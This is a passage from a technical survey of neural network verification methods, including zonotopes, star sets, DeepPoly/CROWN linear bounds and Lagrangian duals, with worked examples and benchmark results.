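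For Example A, set x = ε₁. The first neuron has l = −1.5 and u = 2.5, so λ = 0.625 and μ = 0.46875. The second has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.1875. The outputs are

ŷ₁ = 0.78125 + 1.25ε₁ + 0.46875ε₂
ŷ₂ = 0.5625 − 0.75ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃.

In the sum 1.34375 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.46875ε₂ + 0.1875ε₃, most of the dependence on x has cancelled. The ε coefficients add up to 1.15625, so the range is [0.1875, 2.5]. The upper end is exact, and the lower end is above zero, so the output must be positive, which intervals couldn't prove.

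For Example B, set x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = μ = 0.5, and

ŷ₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃
ŷ₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄.

The sum is 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, with range [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than in the interval result, [0, 4], but the lower bound is looser, even though a sum of ReLUs can't be negative. This happens because the lower edge of the strip, y = λx, is negative wherever x is, so the zonotope gives each of these neurons the range [−1, 2]. A program can compute both the interval and zonotope ranges and intersect them, which gives [0, 3] here.

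A slope of 0 makes the strip horizontal and reproduces the interval [0, u], so the zonotope step could also have kept the lower bound of 0, but its upper bound would then have been 4. The slope that minimizes the strip's area at one neuron does not always give the tightest bound at the output.

### What DeepZ proved

Singh, Gehr and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, letting every pixel change by up to ε. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin and up to 2.5 times faster. Fast-Lin bounds the outputs by linear functions of the inputs. AI2 was slower and much less precise than both.

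DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1 for a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds on average. However, this network had been trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to verify. On a smaller network trained the same way, with 34,688 hidden neurons, the share fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, it was 50% at ε = 0.006. These results are all for networks trained to be easier to verify, and the smaller convolutional networks tested without such training were harder to verify.

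### Growing and shrinking the generator matrix

A larger ε also made DeepZ slower. On the network with 34,688 hidden neurons, the average time rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3, because more neurons became unstable and each added a noise term that had to be propagated through all later layers.

If every layer has p neurons and most are unstable, G has about kp columns after k layers, and multiplying it by the next weight matrix takes about kp³ operations. The total over L layers is on the order of L²p³, compared with Lp² for boxes. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023) give the same orders in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*. Their networks apply one layer repeatedly until the values stop changing, so L has no fixed limit and the quadratic growth in L becomes a serious obstacle.

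The remedy is order reduction, which replaces many generators with fewer while still enclosing the set. One simple version picks a group of noise terms, adds up their absolute coefficients in each coordinate, and replaces the group with one new noise term per coordinate, with that sum as its coefficient. This is sound, but it loses any dependence between coordinates that came from the group. If we did this to all the noise terms of ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ in Example A, their ranges would be [−0.9375, 2.5] and [−0.375, 1.5], and the range of their sum would be [−1.3125, 4]. That is worse than plain intervals, because the strip's negative values remain but the cancellation that compensated for them is lost. The choice of terms to merge therefore matters, and here ε₁ is the term to keep because both neurons share it.

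Müller and colleagues build order reduction into a domain called CH-Zonotope, whose size stays constant. Their method must also check whether one zonotope contains another, which is co-NP-complete for general zonotopes. Even approximate checks can take on the order of p⁶ operations, compared with p³ for CH-Zonotopes. Their verifier, Craft, was two orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods for these networks and reached 25% higher certified accuracy.

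### Constraints, switches and powers

Three variants fix weaknesses of the plain zonotope by changing what the noise terms may do.

A constrained zonotope adds linear inequalities on the noise terms, Aε ≤ b, which lets it represent any bounded convex polyhedron. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes the step for an unstable ReLU neuron, which computes the same strip as DeepZ and then requires y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. This cuts the strip down to the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex set containing the graph of one ReLU. In Example A the constraints force ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ to be at least f(x) for every x, so the lower bound rises to the exact 0.75. In Example B the lower bound returns to 0, while the upper bound stays at 3. Adding up absolute values now ignores the constraints, so tightening each bound requires solving a linear program.

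A hybrid zonotope also has noise terms that can only be −1 or 1. These select between the two linear pieces of a ReLU, so the set can have the same non-convex shape as the network's true output set, and the bounds become exact. Computing these bounds requires mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

A polynomial zonotope can include products and powers of noise terms. For example, the pair (ε, ε²) describes a piece of a parabola exactly, which no ordinary zonotope can do. This is useful for smooth activations that a polynomial approximates well. But each multiplication creates many new terms, and computing a range is harder. The true range of ε² − ε is [−0.25, 2], but bounding ε² by [0, 1] and treating it as independent of ε gives the looser range [−1, 2], which is another instance of the dependency problem.

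### Star sets

A star set is similar to a constrained zonotope. It is the set of all c + Vα for which the variables α satisfy a list of linear inequalities, but the α need not lie in [−1, 1]. Its main advantage is that the two operations needed for a ReLU network each change only half of this description. An affine layer changes only c and V, and restricting the set to inputs where a neuron is on only adds an inequality. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the affine step takes less computation than it does for a polyhedron stored as inequalities on the neurons.

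*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the exact method. At each unstable neuron, the program splits the star in two, sets the neuron to zero in the part where the preactivation is negative, and leaves the other part unchanged. In Example A, the first neuron splits the input interval at −0.25 and the second splits only the right-hand part, at 0.5. This gives three stars, which are the three linear pieces found by hand in the first section. Example B ends with four stars. The union of the stars is the exact output set, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ stars.

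The approximate method keeps a single star and adds one new variable per unstable neuron, constrained by the triangle relaxation. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies it to images. Much of the computation goes into finding which neurons are unstable, since computing a neuron's exact range requires solving linear programs. The method therefore first looks for neurons that obviously can't switch and computes exact ranges only for the rest. A third version, relaxed stars, gives up more precision through an adjustable parameter. Setting the parameter to 0 gives the approximate method, according to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses star sets to verify explanations of a network's decisions.

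The table compares the representations on the two examples.

| Representation | Example A | Example B | How to read off a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | directly |
| Zonotope (DeepZ step) | [0.1875, 2.5] | [−1, 3] | sum of absolute values |
| Constrained zonotope, approximate star | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 3] | linear programs |
| Hybrid zonotope | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 2] | mixed-integer program |
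| Exact stars | [0.75, 2.5] | [0, 2] | linear programs for every star |

*NNV* (2020) describes the tool that implements the exact and approximate star methods. Its developers' main early test was ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Urban and Miné report that the exact method was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex and over 70 times faster than the developers' own method based on polyhedra. The approximate method was about 118 times faster than Reluplex. These networks are small enough for exact splitting, so the ratios are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on image classifiers.

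### Training, rounding and pairs of inputs

Zonotope bounds depend almost smoothly on the network's weights, so a training procedure can optimise the bounds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network B that separates the safe states of a dynamical system from the unsafe ones. B must be positive on every unsafe state and at most zero on every starting state, and it must decrease along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. Earlier methods trained B on sampled states and then ran a separate verifier, repeating both steps if the proof failed. This paper's loss includes zonotope bounds on the three conditions over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that B satisfies them.

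Debbas and colleagues study how far a quantised network's outputs can differ from those of the original network over a set of inputs, using zonotopes to handle the rounding. Engineers often quantise a network to save memory and time, storing its weights and activations as integers of a few bits. After each hidden layer, the quantised network rounds every value to a whole number and clamps it between 0 and a maximum C.

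Rounding followed by clamping is a step function that is flat at both ends. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole function in one strip, so each neuron needs one new noise term instead of separate terms for rounding and clamping. If the input range crosses a rounding threshold but stays within the clamping limits, the strip has slope 1 and extends 0.5 above and below the line y = x. If the range crosses a clamping limit, the slope is lower. They prove that their strip is the narrowest possible in every case. To compare two networks, they pass one zonotope through each, subtract the results and read off the range of the difference.

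The tests covered ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits, using boxes of five sizes around a single input point. The baseline is the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, a verifier that tracks bounds on the quantisation error itself. The table gives the average width of the error bounds, so smaller is better.

| Box radius (in units of 1/256) | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif (symbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
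| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Adding constraints made the zonotope bounds 36% to 39% narrower at every radius but raised the average time from 0.002 to 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for QEBVerif. The constrained zonotope bounds were clearly tighter than QEBVerif's at the two smallest radii but looser at the other three, and QEBVerif's were tighter on average.

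The subtraction is probably the reason. The two zonotopes share no noise terms, so the width of their difference is the sum of their widths, and even two identical networks would get a large error bound. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, which suggests that they mostly reflect how much the outputs vary over the box and how loose both analyses are. Debbas and colleagues tried sharing the noise terms for the input, but the average width barely changed (361.18 instead of 361.11). Each network still creates its own noise terms at every unstable neuron, and these can't cancel.

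A differential zonotope avoids this by propagating the difference itself through the layers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) uses it to compare two inputs to the same network. Global robustness concerns all pairs of nearby inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one test image. The method propagates a zonotope for each input and a third for their difference, all with shared noise terms. At an affine layer, the bias cancels and the difference is multiplied by W, so a small difference stays small even when both inputs range over the whole input space. ReLU layers use a separate step to propagate the difference.

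Previous verifiers for this property could handle about 15 ReLU neurons, while the new one handles networks 500 neurons wide, or six layers of 50. Athavale and colleagues introduce a weaker version of the property, which requires the two predictions to agree only when the network is confident about both. They argue that the original, which doesn't allow a confident prediction to change to a different, unconfident one, can fail even for networks that seem secure.

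## Linear bounds traced back to the input

A zonotope needs an extra noise term for every unstable neuron. Another family of methods bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier values, then combines these bounds into a lower and an upper linear function of the network's inputs. The dual-norm formula gives the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one. Several such methods, published in 2018 and early 2019, differ mainly in the lines they use to bound an unstable ReLU and in whether they work forwards from the inputs or backwards from the output.

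### Symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals give [0, 22], which doesn't prove that the output stays below 20. Both neurons are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. A program that stores their formulas instead of their intervals obtains x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16].

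The tool ReluVal keeps a lower and an upper formula for every neuron, and swaps them when multiplying by a negative weight. At an unstable neuron, it replaces the lower formula with 0 and usually the upper one with the constant u, which discards the dependence on the inputs. Both hidden neurons of Example A are unstable, so ReluVal's first pass gives [0, 4], no better than plain intervals.

ReluVal compensates by halving the input ranges and recomputing the bounds on each half. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. Halving is far less effective with hundreds of inputs, so the same group's next tool, Neurify, replaced the constants with sloping lines.

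### Two lines around a ReLU

For an unstable neuron with preactivation z in [l, u], the graph of ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) with a kink at the origin. The graph is convex, so it lies below the chord that joins its endpoints. It lies above every line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The chord is the tightest upper line, because an upper line can't pass below either endpoint. Neurify, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN all use it, but they choose the slope of the lower line differently.

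Neurify (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*) and Fast-Lin (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*) both make the lower line parallel to the chord, with slope α = u/(u − l). The chord and the lower line form the same strip that DeepZ uses.

DeepPoly, introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), uses a slope of 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. The area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so the slope is 1 if u > −l and 0 if u < −l. CROWN's adaptive rule is the same except when u = −l, where CROWN uses 1 and DeepPoly uses 0.

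Keeping both lower lines would give the tighter triangle relaxation, but a sum of p such neurons would then have 2ᵖ different lower bounds. Singh and colleagues therefore allow only one lower line per neuron.

### The backward pass

Suppose we have preactivation bounds for every hidden neuron and want a lower bound on c·y, a weighted sum of the network's outputs such as a margin. At each layer it reaches, the program keeps a row of coefficients a and a constant d such that a·v + d ≤ c·y, where v is the vector of values at that layer.

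1. Start at the output with a = c and d = 0.
2. At an affine layer Wh + b, add a·b to d and replace a with aW.
3. At a ReLU layer, check the sign of each coefficient aᵢ. If it is positive, use the lower line and multiply aᵢ by αᵢ. If it is negative, the sum is smallest when the neuron's value is largest, so use the chord. With sᵢ = uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ), add −aᵢsᵢlᵢ to d and then multiply aᵢ by sᵢ. Stable neurons keep their coefficient or lose it, and add nothing to d.
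4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs x remain, then concretise. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, the bound is a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖\*.

The procedure for an upper bound is the same, except that the two lines in step 3 are swapped and the last term is added instead of subtracted. The procedure is sound because each step replaces an expression with one that is never larger (or never smaller, for an upper bound). Singh and colleagues call it back-substitution. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* proves the general version, in which any activation function enclosed by two lines can replace ReLU. DeepPoly is still in use. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies it to networks that encode data for transmission.

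### Example A in full

The output of Example A is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = 2x + 0.5 in [−1.5, 2.5] and z₂ = 0.5 − x in [−0.5, 1.5]. Both coefficients are positive (each is 1), so the upper bound replaces each ReLU with its chord and the lower bound replaces each with its lower line.

The chords are 0.625z₁ + 0.9375 and 0.75z₂ + 0.375. Substituting the formulas for z₁ and z₂ gives

f(x) ≤ 0.625(2x + 0.5) + 0.9375 + 0.75(0.5 − x) + 0.375 = 0.5x + 2.

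The maximum over [−1, 1] is 2.5, at x = 1, which is exact. All four methods obtain it.

With parallel lines, the lower bound is

f(x) ≥ 0.625(2x + 0.5) + 0.75(0.5 − x) = 0.5x + 0.6875,

whose minimum is 0.1875, at x = −1. The adaptive rule chooses slope 1 for both neurons, because 2.5 is greater than 1.5 and 1.5 is greater than 0.5. This gives

f(x) ≥ (2x + 0.5) + (0.5 − x) = x + 1,

whose minimum is 0. Parallel lines therefore prove that the output is positive, and the adaptive rule doesn't, even though it encloses a smaller area at both neurons (3 and 0.5, against 3.75 and 0.75). The line x + 1 is the closer of the two to f for every x above −0.625, but the bound depends only on its lowest point, at x = −1.

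In Example B, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the lower function depends on how the rule breaks ties. It is x₁ with parallel lines, 0 with DeepPoly's slopes and 2x₁ with CROWN's. The upper function is x₁ + 2 in every case, so the upper bound is 3.

| Method | Direction | Lower line | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal (no splitting) | forward | constant 0 (upper: constant u) | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
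| Neurify (no splitting) | forward | parallel to chord | [0.1875, 2.5] | [−1, 3] |
| Fast-Lin | backward | parallel to chord | [0.1875, 2.5] | [−1, 3] |
| DeepPoly | backward | slope 0 or 1, 0 in a tie | [0, 2.5] | [0, 3] |
| CROWN | backward | slope 0 or 1, 1 in a tie | [0, 2.5] | [−2, 3] |

Parallel lines give a better lower bound than DeepPoly's slopes in Example A but a worse one in Example B, so neither rule is always better. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a program can also search for good slopes by optimisation.

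### A pass for every layer

The chord at each neuron depends on l and u, so the program must compute preactivation bounds before it can relax the ReLUs. The bounds for the first hidden layer are exact because its preactivations are linear in the inputs. The program then relaxes the first layer's ReLUs and runs a backward pass from every neuron in the second layer to get that layer's bounds. It repeats this process layer by layer up to the output.

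The running example of Singh and colleagues shows what these intermediate passes gain. It extends Example B. Write h₁ and h₂ for the two ReLU outputs, and let the next layer compute p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂. The network's two scores are

o₁ = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q) + 1 and o₂ = ReLU(q).

Since p is Example B's output, a backward pass gives it the range [0, 3] instead of the [0, 4] from intervals. The range of q is [−2, 2], so q is unstable and p is not. Going back from o₁, the program replaces ReLU(p) with p and ReLU(q) with its chord:

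o₁ ≤ p + 0.5q + 2 = 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2 ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 ≤ 5.5.

Plain intervals give an upper bound of 7, and the true maximum is 5. If the program starts from the margin o₁ − o₂ instead, the two copies of ReLU(q) cancel in the first step. The margin then lies in [1, 4], so the network always predicts the first class.

The extra passes account for most of the computation. With n neurons in each layer, the passes from layer k start with an n × n matrix of coefficients. Taking it back through each of the k − 1 earlier layers means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. The total over L layers is about L(L − 1)/2 × n³, which is of order L²n³, the same as for a zonotope analysis in which most neurons are unstable. Intervals need only Ln². With six layers of 1,000 neurons, the leading terms are 15 billion operations for the linear bounds and 6 million for intervals.

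The procedure resembles backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, but takes much more computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) points out that backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, while DeepPoly starts from every layer. In a convolutional network, intermediate layers can have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last one.

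### Cheaper variants

A verifier can save time by stopping each backward pass early and using the concrete bounds already stored at the layer where it stops. In the example above, stopping at h₁ and h₂ would give p the range [0, 4]. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) treats the number of layers crossed as an adjustable parameter and finds that running time rises with it. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests the idea on eight networks with 510 to 88,544 hidden neurons and finds that each further step back brings a smaller gain.

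CROWN-IBP goes further and uses interval propagation for all intermediate bounds. It then runs a single backward pass from the margins, so the time for that pass is proportional to the number of outputs. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for training, which requires new bounds at every step. The training loss mixes the CROWN-IBP bound with the plain interval bound. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, this loss lowered the verified error (the share of test images not proved robust) from 8.55% with interval training alone to 7.02%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the verified error fell from 55.88% to 46.03%.

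Zhang and colleagues also found that linear bounds can be much worse than interval bounds on networks trained with interval bounds. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with the relaxation that Fast-Lin uses. Example B shows how this can happen. As with zonotopes, a lower line with a positive slope lets a ReLU output fall below 0, so CROWN's lower bound is −2 while the interval lower bound is 0.

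A program can also carry linear functions of the inputs forwards, as Neurify does. With n₀ inputs, each layer takes about n²n₀ operations, so the total is of order Ln²n₀, which grows only linearly with depth. This is useful when there are few inputs, such as a brightness and a contrast parameter.

The forward method can be less precise because it fixes each neuron's bounds without accounting for how later layers combine them. In the extended Example B, h₂ enters the upper bound on o₁ with coefficient 1 through p and −0.5 through q. The backward pass adds these to get 0.5 and uses the chord once. The forward pass bounds p with the chord of h₂ and q with its lower line before combining them, so the gap between the two lines doesn't cancel. With DeepPoly's lines, the forward method gives o₁ ≤ 6 instead of 5.5. A zonotope avoids this loss by keeping each gap as a separate noise term, which is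 why DeepZ can work forwards and still match Fast-Lin's precision.

### Networks that branch

In many modern networks, values can reach the output by more than one route. A residual connection, for example, adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Early implementations needed a new derivation by hand for each architecture. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) replaced these derivations with one algorithm for any computational graph without cycles. The accompanying library is auto_LiRPA, short for automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.

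Each type of operation needs one rule that bounds it by linear functions of its inputs. The backward algorithm starts at the output and passes coefficients to each node's predecessors, adding them together where branches meet. It counts each node's unprocessed successors and handles the node only when the count reaches zero. For example, if a ReLU output has coefficient 1 through the residual connection and −0.4 through the layers it skips, the algorithm adds them to get 0.6 before it uses the ReLU's lower linear bound. Xu and colleagues prove the algorithm sound.

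The same library has a forward mode, and it can bound the effect of changing the network's weights as well as its inputs. Only the last step, concretisation, depends on the shape of the input set, so for a sentiment classifier whose input words may change to synonyms, Xu and colleagues replace the dual-norm formula with dynamic programming. They also use these bounds to train networks, and include the loss function in the graph so that they bound a single output instead of one margin per class. This let them apply certified training to Tiny ImageNet, which has too many classes for the earlier methods.

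### The original experiments

The first tests of Fast-Lin and CROWN measured the largest ε that each method could certify. The slopes depend on the preactivation bounds and therefore on ε, so this radius has no direct formula, and the program finds it by binary search. Weng and colleagues averaged the results over 100 MNIST images, each with one randomly chosen rival class. The table gives ℓ∞ distances. The exact minimum comes from Reluplex, which could handle only the small networks.

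| Layers × neurons per layer | Certified by Fast-Lin | Exact minimum | Closest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 × 20 | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.031 | – | 0.129 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.022 | – | 0.148 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.008 | – | 0.130 |

The ratio of the attack distance to the certified radius rises from about 4 to 16 as the large networks go from two layers to four. Most of that gap is probably due to loose bounds, because the attacks came close to the exact minimum on the small networks, though weak attacks could account for some of it. Solving linear programs instead of using Fast-Lin improved the bounds only slightly. On the 3 × 1,024 network, this method certified a radius of 0.024 and took 52.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for Fast-Lin.

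CROWN's adaptive slopes raised the certified radius on the 4 × 1,024 network by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100, and increased the running time on a single processor core from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, they raised the radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the single-core time from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds.

Singh and colleagues instead fixed ε and counted how many of the first 100 test images they could prove robust, leaving out those the network misclassified. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons, at ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the remaining images robust, compared with 46% for DeepZ. With 4,106 hidden neurons, the figures were 79% and 58%. DeepPoly was also up to four times faster than DeepZ on the smaller network. It left fewer neurons unstable, so it had less to relax in later layers.

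On large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI, DeepPoly had a smaller advantage over DeepZ and was slower, because DeepZ made better use of the many zero weights.

| Network (hidden neurons) | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST (34,688) | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
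| MNIST (88,500) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 (62,464) | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 (62,464) | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly at ε = 0.2 on the MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, so parallel lines can also give better results on a large network. DeepPoly did better at the larger perturbations, where more neurons are unstable and the choice of lines matters more.

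## Tuning slopes and dual variables

DeepPoly and CROWN choose the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule, and no such rule is best for every network. A program can instead start with the slopes from one of these rules and search for better ones. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any time. If the preactivation bounds stay fixed, the search cannot find a tighter bound than a linear program built from the triangle relaxation.

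### Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound

For any α between 0 and 1, the line αz lies on or below ReLU(z). If z is positive, αz is at most z because α ≤ 1. If z is negative, αz is at most 0 because α ≥ 0. If the slope is outside this range, the line rises above ReLU(z) on one side of zero. For example, 1.2z exceeds ReLU(z) at z = 1.

In Example A, slopes α₁ and α₂ give

f(x) ≥ α₁(2x + 0.5) + α₂(0.5 − x) = (2α₁ − α₂)x + 0.5(α₁ + α₂),

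and the minimum of the right-hand side over [−1, 1] is

L(α₁, α₂) = 0.5(α₁ + α₂) − |2α₁ − α₂|.

CROWN's slopes of 1 and 1 give a lower bound of 0. Changing them to 0.5 and 1 cancels the x terms and raises the bound to 0.75, the exact minimum of f.

Projected gradient ascent can search for these slopes. It moves them in the direction in which L rises fastest, then resets any slope above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−1.5, 1.5), so a step of size 0.2 leads to (0.7, 1.3), which is reset to (0.7, 1). The bound there is 0.45. The next step overshoots the maximum and lands at (0.4, 1), where the bound is 0.5. Programs usually shrink the step size as they go to reduce such overshooting.

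In Example B, the lower bound is −2 times the larger slope, so setting both slopes to 0 raises CROWN's lower bound from −2 to 0, the exact minimum. Changing the slopes cannot improve the upper bound of 3, because both ReLUs have positive coefficients and the upper bound therefore uses only their chords.

In deeper networks, an upper bound can also depend on the lower slopes, because it uses the lower line of any neuron with a negative coefficient. In the extended Example B, the upper bound on q = h₁ − h₂ is 2 if the lower slope for h₂ is at most 0.5, but 3 if that slope is 1.

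### The triangle linear program

To build the linear program, treat every value in the network as a variable. The affine layers become linear equations, and the input box gives a lower and an upper limit for each input. For an unstable neuron with preactivation z and output y, three inequalities describe the triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The program then minimises the margin. Every real run of the network satisfies the constraints, so the result is never above the true minimum. In 2017, Ehlers used this relaxation in a verifier called Planet.

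The range is [0.75, 2.5] for Example A and [0, 3] for Example B, the same as with constrained zonotopes. At the input (1, 0) in Example B, both preactivations are 1 and each chord allows an output of 1.5, so the outputs can sum to 3. Lowering this upper bound on the same input box requires constraints that involve both neurons jointly.

The linear program has variables for every neuron, so solving it exactly is slow on large networks. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) adds that linear programming solvers typically run on CPUs, while modern verifiers bound thousands of subproblems in parallel on a GPU.

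### Bounds from multipliers

Duality gives valid bounds without an exact solution. Suppose we want to minimise c·v over all v in a simple set, such as a box, that also satisfy Gv ≤ h. Choose any vector β with no negative entries. For every allowed v, the term β·(Gv − h) is zero or negative, so

c·v ≥ c·v + β·(Gv − h).

Dropping the constraint Gv ≤ h and minimising the right-hand side over the whole simple set gives a lower bound on the original minimum, because removing a constraint cannot raise a minimum. The entries of β are called dual variables, or multipliers. The multiplier for an equation can have either sign. The best multipliers recover the linear program's exact value, and any others give a valid but looser bound.

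Choosing a slope α is equivalent to choosing multipliers, because the inequality y ≥ αz is α times the constraint y ≥ z plus 1 − α times the constraint y ≥ 0. In Example A, the best slopes give y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0.5z₁ + z₂, and the right-hand side equals 0.75 for every x.

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) derived the full dual of the triangle program and showed that it has the form of a second network that runs backwards. This network is CROWN's backward pass with each lower slope α left as a free variable.

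Wong and Kolter do not optimise α. They fix it at u/(u − l), the slope of Fast-Lin's lower line, so one backward pass gives the bound without a solver. This was fast enough to use during training, and they produced a convolutional MNIST classifier with a provable error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1. However, the bound can be much looser than the linear program's. In Example A, the fixed slopes give 0.1875, while the linear program gives 0.75.

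### Relaxing the links between layers

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, keep the activation functions exact and relax the equations that connect the variables. For Example A, they would minimise

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + μ₁(z₁ − 2x − 0.5) + μ₂(z₂ − 0.5 + x)

while x, z₁ and z₂ vary independently within their intervals. The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ penalise values that don't fit together. Each variable now has its own small problem. For z₁ and z₂, the program only needs to check l, 0 and u. With both multipliers at 0 the bound is 0, the same as from intervals. With μ₁ = −0.5 and μ₂ = −1, x cancels, the terms in z₁ and z₂ each have a minimum of 0, and the constants add up to 0.75.

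In a deeper network, a second set of multipliers relaxes the equations between each preactivation and its activation. The bound is a concave function of all the multipliers, so a subgradient method (gradient ascent adapted to functions with kinks) cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. Wong and Kolter's version is not concave, because slopes from different layers multiply each other.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that their dual is equivalent to the dual of the triangle program for ReLU networks. Their dual also works for other activation functions, as long as the one-variable problems are solvable. The input set can be non-convex, such as the set of images that differ from the original in at most k pixels.

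Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, relax fewer equations. They start from the triangle program and group each activation layer with the affine layer after it. Neighbouring groups share a vector of preactivations, so each group gets its own copy, and multipliers ρ penalise differences between the two copies. Each group can be solved in closed form by checking the three corners of each neuron's triangle. The difference between the copies is the direction in which to change ρ.

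Both duals converge to the same value, but Bunel and colleagues prove that before convergence, theirs is at least as tight as the other if it reuses the other's multipliers μ. They also tried a proximal method, which adds a squared penalty for disagreement and lets the program calculate the best step size.

With equal average running times on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the proximal method gave the tightest bounds on average of the three iterative methods, followed by plain ascent on ρ and then the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. All three gave tighter bounds than Wong and Kolter's single pass. The commercial solver Gurobi gave the tightest bounds overall but was extremely slow, and stopping it early made its bounds much worse without saving a comparable amount of time.

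Looser bounds can still lead to faster proofs. When Bunel and colleagues used the methods inside branch-and-bound on a deeper CIFAR-10 network, Gurobi averaged 3,007 seconds per property and timed out on 54% of properties. The proximal method averaged 385 seconds and timed out on 6.8%, even though it solved over five times as many subproblems. Hardware explains part of the gap, since Gurobi ran on one CPU core and the proximal method bounded 200 subproblems at once on a GPU.

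### α-CROWN

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, returned to the slopes and optimised them directly. Their method, α-CROWN, solves

max over α of min over x of L(x, α),

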